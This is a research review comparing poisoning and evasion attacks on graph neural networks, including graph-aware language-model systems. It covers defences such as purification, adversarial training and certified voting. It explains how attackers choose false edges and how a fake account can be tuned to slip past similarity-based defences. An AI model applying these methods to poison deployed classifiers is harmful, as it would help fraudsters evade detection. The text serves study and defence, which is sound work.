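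Zügner and Günnemann adapted Nettack to lower accuracy across a whole graph by attacking a new random node with each edge change. On Citeseer, the GCN's misclassification rate reached 31.9% under this attack, compared with 34.6% under Metattack. Edge changes chosen with the model's weights held fixed can therefore do some general damage. The adapted version was too slow to finish on the other two graphs within three days.

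For some models, the attacker doesn't need unrolling. Liu and colleagues attack label propagation, where a matrix formula gives the final predictions from the labels and the graph. Replacing the training procedure with this formula turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary one, much as happened with DeepWalk. Their attacker can flip the labels of training items. In a task with 50,000 images of handwritten digits, 50 of them labelled, flipping two labels reduced the method to guessing. That result requires control over labels, which the owner of a test node doesn't have.

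### What later attacks changed

Most later untargeted attacks still used the meta-gradient, with changes meant to correct its errors. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. EpoAtk considers edges other than the one with the largest gradient, since that edge may not be the best one to flip. AtkSE averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the graph and over successive steps to make it more stable.

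A third method, GraD, changes the attack loss. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) shows that under earlier attack losses, nodes with low confidence tend to produce the largest gradients, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor Z_v − Y_v. If the model gives a node's class a probability of 0.05, this factor has size 0.95 for that class, compared with 0.4 at a probability of 0.6. The attacker therefore spends much of the budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. GraD's loss directs the changes towards nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

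Yoon and colleagues identify another tendency that helps explain the exchange experiment. They let each attack change 5% of the edges in Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes had labels, and counted how many changes involved labelled nodes. PGD in the table is an attack that uses gradients but doesn't differentiate through training. The counts are averages, so some contain halves.

| Attack | Both nodes labelled | One node labelled | Neither node labelled |
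|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| EpoAtk | 31.5 | 151.0 | 0.0 |
| AtkSE | 20.0 | 162.5 | 0.0 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

About 81% of possible node pairs contain no labelled node, yet the four meta-gradient attacks almost never choose one. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the part of the meta-gradient that passes through training. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so edges at those nodes affect the weights most. When Yoon and colleagues held the surrogate's weights fixed, the attack chose more pairs without labelled nodes.

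They call this concentration on labelled nodes a bias and argue that it makes the attacker miss harmful edges between unlabelled nodes. Their attack, Metacon, adds a term to the surrogate's training loss that also covers unlabelled nodes, and they report that it does more damage than earlier meta-gradient attacks. But an attacker who wants to spoil a plain GCN's weights has good reason to connect false neighbours to labelled nodes, because the GCN also trains only on those nodes. The owner of a test account can make such a connection by befriending an account whose label the company knows.

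Other researchers changed what the attacker can edit or which task the attack disrupts. Jin and colleagues describe NIPA, in which the attacker adds fake nodes to the training graph and uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels one at a time. Li and colleagues used the meta-gradient to attack link prediction by the variational graph auto-encoder.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tests two systems that feed graph data into a language model, using graphs altered by the older attacks Nettack and Metattack. For one of the systems, LLaGA, the experimenters retrain only the projector, a small component that converts sequences of nodes into inputs for the language model, so the attack can't change the language model's own weights.

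In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested systems in which a language model turns each node's text into features for a graph neural network. They combined eight ways of producing the features with three kinds of network, including the GCN and GraphSAGE, and trained all 24 combinations on poisoned data. Across six attacks on the edges and three on the text, these systems were more accurate than a baseline with simpler text features and lost a smaller share of their accuracy. One of the four datasets was released after many of the language models, so those models are less likely to have been trained on its answers.

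Ma and colleagues' text attacks combine evasion and poisoning. The attacker alters a node's text to mislead a language model whose weights stay fixed, and the graph network then trains on the resulting features. They also found that changing text and edges together did more damage than changing either alone. Their attacker knows the graph, the texts and some labels but not the victim model, and so has to design the changes on a surrogate. Part of the apparent robustness could therefore come from changes that transfer poorly to the victim. An attacker whose surrogate used the same language-model features as the victim might do better.

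## Which kind of attack does more damage in experiments

Metattack's edge changes did far more harm after the model was retrained than before. But Metattack is designed to spoil training, so a fair comparison of poisoning and evasion needs other experiments.

Researchers have compared evasion and poisoning in two ways. Some compute a single set of changes to the graph, test the model with its old weights, then retrain it and test again. This isolates the effect of retraining, but the changes usually suit one attack better than the other. Others let each attacker search for its own changes under the same budget. This comes closer to measuring which attack is worse, but the result also depends on how good each search is, and effective poisoning changes are harder to find. A poisoner can always make the same edge changes as the evasion attacker, so if those would do more harm after retraining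 than the poisoner's own, the poisoning search has missed a better attack.

The number of targets also matters. Five changes can replace all the neighbours of one node but do little to a thousand nodes. Evasion leaves the weights fixed, so each change affects only nearby predictions, whereas poisoning changes the weights and can affect every prediction. We should therefore expect poisoning to do more damage relative to evasion as the number of targets grows.

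### Separate attacks with the same budget

Erdogan and colleagues let each attacker change 5% of the edges and search for its own changes. Both attackers used PR-BCD, a method that assigns probabilities to possible edge changes and uses gradients to raise those of the harmful ones. It works on one random block of node pairs at a time, which keeps memory use low on large graphs. The poisoning version also accounts for training, as Metattack does.

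The victim models were trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, and the training graph included the test nodes. The attacks were designed to lower accuracy on those test nodes, which made up 10% of the graph. Besides the GCN, the victims included GAT, APPNP, GPRGNN and RGCN. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, APPNP and GPRGNN pass information over longer distances, and RGCN is meant to resist attacks. The victims' accuracy on the clean graphs was between 62% and 82%.

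Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in per cent after evasion, after poisoning and after an attack that combines them.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41 / 46 / 35 | 41 / 40 / 38 | 41 / 12 / 3 |
| GAT | 22 / 48 / 29 | 27 / 41 / 30 | 38 / 41 / 20 |
| APPNP | 48 / 64 / 51 | 45 / 56 / 47 | 46 / 21 / 9 |
| GPRGNN | 46 / 53 / 40 | 34 / 44 / 33 | 42 / 28 / 8 |
| RGCN | 44 / 74 / 52 | 39 / 59 / 47 | 43 / 42 / 15 |

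Evasion did more damage than poisoning in 10 of the 15 cases, including all five on Cora. Poisoning did much more damage than evasion in only three cases, all on Pubmed. On Cora, poisoning left RGCN's accuracy unchanged at 74%, while evasion lowered it to 44%.

Some of evasion's lead may come from a weak search for poisoning attacks. For GAT on Cora, evasion cut accuracy to 22%, while poisoning cut it to 48%. If the evasion attack's edge changes still worked after retraining, a poisoner could have made the same changes and done much better. Erdogan and colleagues don't report testing this, so their figures may understate what a poisoner could do.

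In the combined attack, the attacker changes the graph once before training and again afterwards. In the notation used earlier, the problem is

maximise L_atk(f_θ*(G″)) over G′ in Φ(G), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G′))

and G″ is the graph that an evasion attacker would then make from G′ to do the most harm to the model with weights θ*. The simplest version spends half the budget on an ordinary poisoning attack and the other half on evasion. A more elaborate version simulates the later evasion attack during each step of the poisoning search. It did slightly better in most cases, but often by less than the standard error.

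The combined attack did more damage than poisoning alone in all 15 cases, but less than evasion alone in six of them. In those six, an attacker who could choose how to divide the budget would have spent all of it on evasion. The equal split therefore understates the damage a combined attacker could do.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran inductive experiments, in which they added the test nodes only after training. In these, poisoning lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 75% to 68%, whereas it lowered accuracy from 78% to 46% when the test nodes were in the training graph. Accuracy under evasion was about the same in both settings (42% and 41%). Transductive learning thus made poisoning much more effective. This may be mainly because the poisoner can also give the test nodes false neighbours, which are still there when the model makes its predictions, rather than because of changes to the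 model's weights.

### Few labels and many test nodes

In another experiment, Erdogan and colleagues kept the budget at 5% and varied the number of test nodes for a GCN. With very few test nodes, every attack reduced accuracy to zero. As the number grew, evasion became much weaker on all three graphs. Poisoning weakened too, but less, and the difference was greatest on Pubmed.

They attribute this to the poisoner's ability to rearrange the graph so that less information from the labelled nodes reaches the test nodes. In a GCN, labels affect other nodes only through the weights, which training fits to the combined features of each labelled node and its neighbourhood. An attacker who corrupts those neighbourhoods can therefore affect predictions for distant nodes. Pubmed is especially vulnerable because only 60 of its 19,717 nodes are labelled.

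The budget per node shows how large this difference is. The table counts each undirected edge once and gives the GCN's accuracy.

| Graph | Changes allowed | Per test node | Per labelled node | After evasion | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 264 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 41% | 46% |
| Citeseer | about 228 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 41% | 40% |
| Pubmed | about 2,216 | 1.1 | 37 | 41% | 12% |

The evasion attacker could make roughly one change per test node on each graph and did similar damage on all three. The poisoner could make about 37 changes per labelled node on Pubmed, but fewer than two on the other graphs. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the graphs also differ in other ways, and Erdogan and colleagues did not vary the number of labels separately.

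Blocked label information can't be the whole explanation, though. Pubmed has three classes, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The poisoned GCN was right only 12% of the time, so the altered graph must have pushed its predictions toward the wrong classes.

### Where the poisoning edges go

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, counted where Metattack makes its changes on Cora, with 10% of the nodes used for training. With a 5% budget, Metattack made 253 changes. Of these, 238 added or removed an edge between a training node and a test node, 13 involved two training nodes, and only 2 involved two test nodes. Yoon and colleagues' counts on Citeseer, given earlier, show the same concentration.

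Li and colleagues then varied the size of the training set. For each part of the graph, they divided its share of the attacker's changes by its share of the original edges. A score of 1 means the attacker changes that part in proportion to its number of edges. The table gives results for Metattack with a 10% budget.

| Training nodes | Train–train score | Train–test score | Test–test score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
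|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.88 | 4.86 | 0.01 | 83.6% | 71.6% |
| 30% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 0.29 | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.30 | 1.63 | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 3.43 | 8.89 | 93.7% | 79.4% |

Metattack concentrates its edits on either the training nodes or the test nodes, whichever group is smaller, where each node receives a larger share of the budget. It does the least damage when the two groups are the same size. When 90% of the nodes are in the training set, it mostly edits the graph around the few test nodes, as an evasion attacker would. This still counts as poisoning because the model is retrained after the attack, but much of the damage probably doesn't come from changes to the weights.

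Li and colleagues explain the pattern as a shift between training and test data. They average the features of each node and its neighbours, then compare the distributions of these averages for training and test nodes of the same class. In a clean graph the two distributions should match. An attacker who adds false neighbours to the training nodes makes them differ, and the model learns a rule that fits the training nodes but not the test nodes.

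Suppose every account on a social network has four friends, three of them in its own class. If a model averages each account with its friends, 80% of the average comes from the account's own class. An attacker adds 100 false friendships, spread evenly over the labelled accounts, each linking a labelled account to an unlabelled one of the other class. With 100 labelled accounts, each gains one false friend, and the share from its own class falls to 4/6, or 67%. With 25 labelled accounts, each gains four, and the share falls to 4/9, or 44%.

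In the second case, the surroundings of known fraudsters look more honest than those of known honest accounts. A model trained on them learns to associate honest-looking surroundings with fraud, so it misclassifies unlabelled accounts, because most of these still have normal surroundings. Something similar may explain why the GCN scored well below chance on Pubmed.

Li and colleagues prove a general version under the simplifying assumptions that there are two classes, every node has the same number of neighbours, the features follow normal distributions, and at least half of each node's neighbours share its class. If an attacker spreads a fixed number of false edges evenly over the training nodes, a smaller training set leads to a larger shift. The theorem covers only the shift, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't predict how many errors the shift will cause.

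None of this helps an evasion attacker, because once the weights are fixed, false neighbours around a training node matter only if that node is close to a target. A set of edges that works well for poisoning may therefore be almost useless for evasion, as Zügner and Günnemann found when they swapped weights and graphs.

A poisoner can also target the wrong nodes. The gradient attack PGD changed edges around the training nodes regardless of how many there were. It lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 77.9% when 10% of the nodes were in the training set. With 90%, it lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, while Metattack lowered it by 14 points. A researcher who had tested only PGD would have concluded that poisoning is harmless when many nodes are labeled.

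For a company that looks for fraud, this means poisoning is a greater danger when the company has investigated only a few accounts. The attacker must also know or guess which accounts those are and be able to change their connections.

### The same edges before and after retraining

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, used knowledge of how each defence works to design attacks against it. They tested evasion and poisoning, and also reused edges computed for evasion as poison. Most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended network. A defence tested only against general-purpose attacks can therefore look much safer than it is. Reusing the evasion edges also shows how much harm a poisoner can do without solving the bilevel problem, which Erdogan and colleagues' comparison does not check.

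Ngo and colleagues test the same edges in both ways on a much larger scale. Their 2026 benchmark covers six published attacks and a simple baseline on six graphs, and required more than 453,000 training runs. In each run they attack 50 targets, one at a time. They chose the ten targets with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the widest margin, the ten with the narrowest margin, and ten at random.

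The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after one edge change, first with the old weights and then after retraining. GOttack is similar to Nettack but is faster and considers fewer candidate edges. The baseline picks edges partly at random, guided by node degrees and features.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% → 33.5% | 28.1% → 36.4% | 33.7% → 34.1% |
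| PR-BCD | 32.1% → 32.8% | 34.5% → 34.3% | 29.6% → 29.6% |
| GOttack | 28.5% → 33.3% | 25.6% → 34.3% | 35.9% → 35.6% |
| Simple baseline | 13.2% → 15.5% | 15.2% → 16.3% | 10.9% → 9.7% |

The attacks still did damage after the model was retrained, but the strongest attack changed. On Cora and Citeseer, PR-BCD did the most damage when the weights were fixed (evasion), but Nettack did more after retraining (poisoning).

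Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is significantly more effective than evasion on these three graphs. Averaged over four undefended models, Nettack's success rate with one change was higher under poisoning than under evasion on Cora (32.6% against 26.7%) and Citeseer (34.8% against 26.1%), but slightly lower on Pubmed (30.1% against 31.0%). Erdogan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with poisoning strongest on Pubmed. The two results are compatible, because Pubmed has 44,000 edges and a single edge change can hardly alter the weights, while the 2,200 changes made by Erdogan and colleagues can.

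On the even larger ogbn-arxiv, retraining made almost no difference. The SGA attack, which searches only the part of the graph around the target, made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets with one change and 58.7% with five, both before and after retraining. Most of the other attacks could not finish within the 120-hour limit, so this result is based on three attacks and two victim models.

The way the benchmark selects targets may explain part of the increase on the smaller graphs. It includes only targets that the original model classified correctly, so the error rate before any attack is zero. A second model trained on the clean graph with different random starting weights would probably misclassify some of the narrow-margin targets. The benchmark counts such errors as successful poisoning. Retraining the model on the unaltered graph would show how many of these errors there are, but the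 benchmark does not include this control.

Noise from retraining could be a larger problem for unstable models. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. On Squirrel, the defence RUNG misclassified 2.1% of targets under the simple baseline with fixed weights and 11.3% after retraining. Under FGA, a gradient-based attack, the figure rose from 1.9% to 20.5%. The larger rise under FGA suggests that the poison itself had some effect, but the rise under the baseline could be mostly noise.

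Ngo and colleagues also write that poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion. They cite Nettack's average success rate, which defences lowered from 49.1% to 32.2% under evasion and from 53.6% to 23.6% under poisoning. But in their averages over all attacks with one change, poisoning succeeded more often than evasion in 36 of the 41 combinations of a defence and a graph. The differences were often small, as with the defence GNNGuard on Cora (7.4% under evasion and 8.2% under poisoning). The claim may hold for Nettack, or for larger budgets, but not for attacks in general.

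Other experimental choices matter about as much as the choice between evasion and poisoning. Selecting targets by degree instead of at random lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average. Tuning the victim model changed SGA's success against one network, GIN, by an average of 15 points under poisoning. Results from two papers that use different targets or untuned models could therefore easily differ on which kind of attack does more damage.

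### The claim that poisoning is more damaging

Ma and colleagues justify their focus on poisoning by stating that such attacks "are more damaging than evasion attacks". They cite *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024), which says poisoning attacks are stronger because they modify the training data directly. This explains how poisoning could do more harm, but it isn't a measurement. Ma and colleagues' own experiments can't show which kind of attack does more damage either, because they retrain every graph network on the altered data and never attack one with fixed weights.

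Poisoning does not generally do more damage than evasion. When each attack had its own search and the same budget, evasion did more damage in two thirds of Erdogan and colleagues' transductive cases. In the 2026 benchmark, poisoning did modestly more damage than evasion on small graphs but no more on ogbn-arxiv. However, poisoning does more damage when the attacker can make many changes per labelled node, as on Pubmed.

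Evasion also did more damage than poisoning in tests on systems that combine graphs with language models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that poisoning with Nettack or Metattack lowered performance by at most 11%, while evasion lowered it by up to 51%. The 51% loss was for LLaGA on Cora, and the same model lost 19% under evasion on Pubmed.

The paper attributes the resistance to poisoning to robust representations and the extra context that the language model provides. This doesn't explain the difference between the attacks, because the same language model is present in an evasion attack. A more likely reason is that retraining lets the projector, which links the graph data to the language model, adapt to the altered graph. In an evasion attack, the false edges appear only after training, so the projector can't adapt to them. The result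 also provides little evidence about poisoning a whole system, because the language model's own weights stay the same.

The damage from poisoning also varies widely on a single graph. Ma and colleagues used Metattack to change 20% of Pubmed's edges, and the accuracy of a GCN with simple text features fell from 86% to 74%. With features from TAPE, which uses a language model's explanation of each text, the GCN still reached 85%. Erdogan and colleagues changed only 5% of the same graph's edges and reduced a GCN's accuracy to 12%.

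The number of labels is probably one reason for this gap. Ma and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, or about 1,970, which gave their attacker four or five changes per labelled node instead of 37. They also used a different attack and tested on 80% of the nodes instead of 10%, so the two studies don't show how much of the gap comes from the number of labels.

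## Whether the defender has a clean copy of the graph

A researcher who tests an attack has both the clean graph and the altered one, but an operator under attack may have only the altered one. In an evasion attack, the operator trained on the clean graph and could have kept a copy, so they may be able to ignore the attacker's changes. In a poisoning attack, the operator may never have had a clean graph, and without one, an unnoticeable change is hard to define.

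### Undoing evasion with a stored graph

Suppose the company in the three-account example saves its graph when it trains its model on 1 June. On 10 June, t's owner unfriends the known fraudster a and befriends the honest account b. The fraud probability for t falls from 0.95 to 0.82 if the company applies its model to the current graph, but stays at 0.95 if it uses the saved graph, whatever t's owner does after 1 June.

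Gosch and colleagues generalised this idea in their 2023 paper on adversarial training. They take any graph neural network f and add a memory that replaces whatever graph it receives with the clean training graph G. The modified model f̃ then gives the same predictions for every altered graph G′, because f̃(G′) = f(G). Let L_clean(f) be the number of test nodes that f misclassifies on the clean graph, and L_adv(f) the number it misclassifies after the most harmful change the budget allows. Their first proposition is

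L_clean(f) = L_clean(f̃) = L_adv(f̃)

So the memory costs no accuracy on the clean graph, and an attack adds no errors, however large the budget.

The second proposition is about adversarial training, in which the operator looks for the weights θ that minimise L_adv. This is normally a hard problem, because the most harmful change differs from one set of weights to another. In practice, the operator attacks the current model at each training step and trains on the resulting graph. With a memory, none of this is necessary. If θ* are the weights with the fewest errors on the clean graph, then

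L_adv(f̃_θ*) = min_θ L_adv(f̃_θ) ≤ min_θ L_adv(f_θ)

The proof is short. An attacker can always leave the graph alone, so a model makes at least as many errors under the worst attack as on the clean graph. Therefore no choice of weights can have a lower error under the worst attack than the lowest error achievable on the clean graph, and the model with weights θ* and a memory achieves that error.

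The memory would be a poor defence in practice, because the company would also ignore every genuine friendship formed after 1 June. In a transductive benchmark, however, the attacker's edits are the only difference between the training graph and the test graph, so a model that ignores all changes gets a perfect robustness score.

### What adversarial training had learned

Earlier researchers hadn't built such a memory into their models, so their results could still have been sound. To check, Gosch and his co-authors trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The attacks used in training could change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust, and combining it with self-training was only slightly better than self-training alone. They found the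 same pattern with other networks, on Citeseer, and with a 5% limit on changed edges.

They attribute this to a leak of information about the test nodes. Self-training uses labels predicted from the clean graph, including labels for the test nodes. The final model then learns to predict the same labels when the edges have changed, so it is trained on the nodes later used to test it.

How well a network can memorise these answers depends on its design. A GCN always averages over neighbours, so it can't disregard the edges. GPRGNN, one of the networks in Erdogan and colleagues' comparison, first computes a list of scores H from each node's own features and then predicts

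softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + …)

where training sets the numbers γ. If γ₀ is 1 and the others are 0, the model is a plain network that never reads the edges. Gosch and his co-authors trained a GPRGNN with self-training and with attacks that could make as many changes as the graph had edges. The table gives its test accuracy under the most harmful of the four or five attacks they tried on each graph.

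| Graph | No attack | Changes equal to 25% of edges | Changes equal to 100% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

These figures are less remarkable because the model was no longer using the edges. It had learned to behave much like a plain network that has memorised which label goes with which features. Kipf and Welling's plain network, trained on the known labels, got only 55.1% on Cora. The GPRGNN could do far better because the predicted labels it memorised came from a model that had used the clean edges.

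### Why new test nodes change the result

In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph after training, so a stored copy of the training graph doesn't contain them. The operator has to classify them using the current graph, and neither proposition holds. The same applies if no nodes are added or removed but their genuine connections change, because the stored copy is then out of date.

Gosch and colleagues also ran experiments with the test nodes removed from the training graph. The table gives accuracy on Cora after a PR-BCD evasion attack with a budget of about a quarter of the test nodes' edges.

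| Training method | GCN | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Self-training | 48.7% | 60.8% |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 49.1% | 66.3% |

The near-perfect robustness disappeared. The GPRGNN with both kinds of training had an accuracy of 79.9% before the attack and 66.3% after it. (The comparison with the transductive result isn't exact, because the attacks used in training were smaller here, at 20% of the edges.)

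Self-training still helped, although no test nodes were available to leak, so the leak can't be the only reason self-training makes models more robust. For the GCN, self-training again accounted for nearly all of the improvement, 4.6 points out of 5.0. Adversarial training added another 5.5 points for the GPRGNN, so it has some value with a network that can adjust how it uses the edges. The transductive tests could not separate this benefit from memorisation.

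*EvA* makes the same objection to transductive tests and describes an evasion attack on inductively trained models. The attack starts with random sets of edge changes, keeps the most harmful sets and recombines them. The paper uses the same inductive setup to attack conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

Even with the test nodes removed from training, the operator can still use a stored graph to restore any edge between two training nodes. *EvA* therefore considers only edge changes that involve at least one node under attack.

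The KDD Cup 2020, a contest on node injection, had the same weakness. Attackers added nodes to a large academic graph whose test nodes were available during training. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* that a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and treat all others as injected. In their benchmark, the genuine test nodes are also new to the model, so a defender can't identify an injected node just because it is unfamiliar.

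### When the training graph is already poisoned

A saved graph protects the company only against later changes. If t's owner moves the friendship on 30 May, the graph saved on 1 June already contains the false edge. The fraud probability for t is then 0.50 on both the saved graph and the current one.

Papers on poisoning usually require the altered graph to stay close to the clean one so the operator won't notice the attack. Nettack, for example, has a budget and a test that compares the two graphs' degrees. Zheng and colleagues list unnoticeability under poisoning as one of the field's poorly defined scenarios because it ignores what defenders can really do. They avoid the problem by assuming operators train on trusted data.

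An operator who has the clean graph could compare it with the altered one and would notice even a single false edge, but would also train on the clean graph, so the poison would have no effect. Without the clean graph, the operator has nothing to compare the altered graph with, so how similar the two graphs are doesn't show whether the operator would find the altered one suspicious.

The first half of the dilemma holds only if a clean copy is as good as the current graph. A company might have a clean copy from last year that lacks all the accounts opened since. Or it might have daily backups but not know when the attack began. It would then have to choose between old data it trusts and recent data it doesn't, and poison in the recent data could still do harm.

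One reply to the second half is that an operator can judge whether a graph is plausible without seeing the original. For example, a company knows roughly how many friends people have and how similar friends tend to be. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* develops a check of this kind, though for evasion. It measures the homophily of each node u, meaning its similarity to its neighbours, as the cosine similarity between X_u and

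r_u = Σ X_j / √(d_j d_u), summed over the neighbours j of u

where X_j holds the features of node j and d_j is its degree. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposing directions. When the attacker chose the features of injected nodes only to cause errors, many nodes ended up with a homophily far outside the original range. The paper argues that database administrators could easily detect and remove such nodes.

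The paper's formal definition of an unnoticeable attack still compares homophily before and after the attack, which requires the clean graph. But the paper also proposes a practical test of whether the false edges survive a defence that removes unlikely edges. Such a defence needs only the current graph, so an operator could apply the same test to a training graph that may be poisoned.

Another reply is that a noticeable attack can still succeed. Nobody inspects millions of friendships by hand, and a company that suspects an attack may still not know which edges are false. A budget can also represent the attacker's resources, such as fifty fake accounts. The experiments then measure the damage this attacker can do, whether or not anyone notices.

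Besides making an attack harder to detect, limits help ensure that a changed prediction is actually an error. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, the new ones may be good evidence for a different topic, so the model may not be wrong to change its prediction. Gosch and colleagues found that in most cases where an attack limited only by a total budget succeeded, it had changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. They therefore also limited the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down.

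On Cora-ML, an evasion attack with a 25% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.5% to 38.0% without this limit and to 48.5% with it, so most of the damage didn't depend on replacing whole neighbourhoods. The researcher needs the clean graph to enforce the limit, but the argument for the limit doesn't assume that the operator has a clean graph.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

An operator without a clean copy can try to remove the false edges before using the graph, a step researchers call purification. The simplest method deletes every edge between two nodes whose features have a cosine similarity below a threshold.

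Suppose each account has two features, profile length and posting rate, both measured relative to the average. A fraudster's account has features (2, 1), and its only friend has (1, 1). The company's model averages the posting rates of an account and its friends and predicts fraud if the result is positive. The fraudster creates a fake account with features (0, −5) and befriends it, which lowers the average posting rate from 1 to −1, so the model predicts "honest". But the similarity between the fraudster's account and the fake one is

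(2 × 0 + 1 × (−5)) / (√5 × 5) = −0.45

If the company deletes every edge with a similarity of zero or less, it removes this edge and keeps the edge to the genuine friend, which has a similarity of 0.95.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proves a general result of this kind for a simplified network. It converts an attack that adds edges between existing nodes into an injection attack, in which a new node replaces each added edge. Without a defence, injection can do at least as much harm as adding edges. If the operator deletes every edge whose endpoints are no more similar than the least similar genuinely linked pair, injection does no more harm than adding edges. That threshold again comes from the clean graph, although the paper notes that a threshold of zero can be enough when linked nodes are generally similar.

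In the paper's experiments, GNNGuard, a defence that weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes, stopped nearly all the damage from ordinary injection attacks. It was less effective against attacks that link existing nodes. This makes sense because existing nodes have realistic features, while an attacker who optimises a fake node's features tends to make them unlike the target's.

An attacker who expects purification can plan for it. In the example, the fraudster could give the fake account a longer profile and features (3, −5). The posting rate is as low as before, so the model still predicts "honest", but the similarity is now

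(2 × 3 + 1 × (−5)) / (√5 × √34) = 0.08

and the edge survives. The paper automates this by rewarding the attacker for the homophily of the injected nodes as well as for the errors they cause. In tests with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, injection attacks with this reward got past the defences based on homophily and did much more damage than earlier ones.

A higher threshold would catch the longer profile but also delete more genuine edges. The method suits graphs such as Squirrel even less, because linked pages there often belong to different classes.

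### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate avoids the need to identify false edges. It proves that a prediction would stay the same under any attack within a stated budget. For poisoned edges and labels, Gosch and colleagues obtain one in their 2026 paper by adapting a method that Levine and Feizi designed for images. The version for edges works as follows:

1. Assign every edge to one of k groups, using a fixed function of the features of its two end nodes.
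2. Train a separate classifier on each group of edges, together with all the nodes, features and labels.
3. Let each classifier predict the target's class, and choose the class with the most votes.

An edge's group doesn't depend on any other edge, so adding or deleting one edge affects only one classifier. The other classifiers train on the same data as before and cast the same votes. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result can't change unless the attacker makes more than

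r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − τ) / 2⌋

changes, where τ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the certificate uses the rival that gives the smallest r.

Suppose the company trains 24 classifiers, of which 16 classify t as fraudulent and 8 as honest, and ties go to "honest". Then r = ⌊(16 − 8 − 1)/2⌋ = 3. Three changes can flip at most three votes, which leaves "fraudulent" ahead by 13 to 11. A fourth could tie the vote at 12 to 12, which would clear t. Moving a friendship from a to b counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition, which may fall in different groups. The owner of t therefore can't clear it by moving one friendship, but might by moving two.

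The company can count the votes on the graph it has, even if someone has already poisoned it. The theorem applies to any two graphs that differ by at most r changes, whichever is clean. If the attacker made no more than three changes, the clean graph would have led to the same prediction for t. This shows that the attacker didn't cause the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

More classifiers allow a larger r, although it can never exceed k/2. But graphs have too few edges and labels to divide among many classifiers. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 groups leaves each group with about ten edges for 2,810 nodes. With more than about 30 groups, the vote was less accurate than a plain network. Splitting the labels into 80 groups lowered a GCN's accuracy on the same graph from 79% to about 40%. By contrast, CIFAR-10 has enough labelled images for 1,000 groups, which gives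 a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 label flips.

Gosch and his co-authors fill the gaps by self-training within each group. When they split the edges, each classifier predicts the nodes' classes, links nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and trains again. When they split the labels instead, each classifier spreads its few labels to nearby nodes by label propagation and then adds its own most confident predictions. Each group uses only its own share of the possibly poisoned edges or labels, so one false edge or label still affects only one vote.

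Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, it was 66.5% when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels and 36.2% when the attacker could flip 10%. An older exact method, LabelCert, reached 68.7% and 32.6% at the same rates. The 66.5% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points over repeated runs. LabelCert can handle only about 20 to 40 labels, so 5% of them is one or two flips.

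The certificate for edges can offer less benefit. After self-training, the vote's accuracy without an attack was typically between 70% and 80%. Plain networks, the baseline for any defence against edge changes, scored between 68% and 74% on the four main graphs. PGNNCert, an earlier certificate that also divided the graph, was less accurate than the plain network on every graph in the comparison. When the attacker could change both labels and edges, the smaller graphs could be divided into only about ten groups, and the new method certified almost nothing against even one change.

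The certificates also cover few edge changes compared with the number made in the attack experiments. With 800 groups, no certificate can cover more than 400 changes, while Erdogan and colleagues' poisoner made about 2,200 on Pubmed, where the model had only 60 labels. The certificates were tested with labels for 30% of Pubmed's nodes, nearly 6,000, so the tests give little evidence about models with few labels, where poisoning seems most dangerous.

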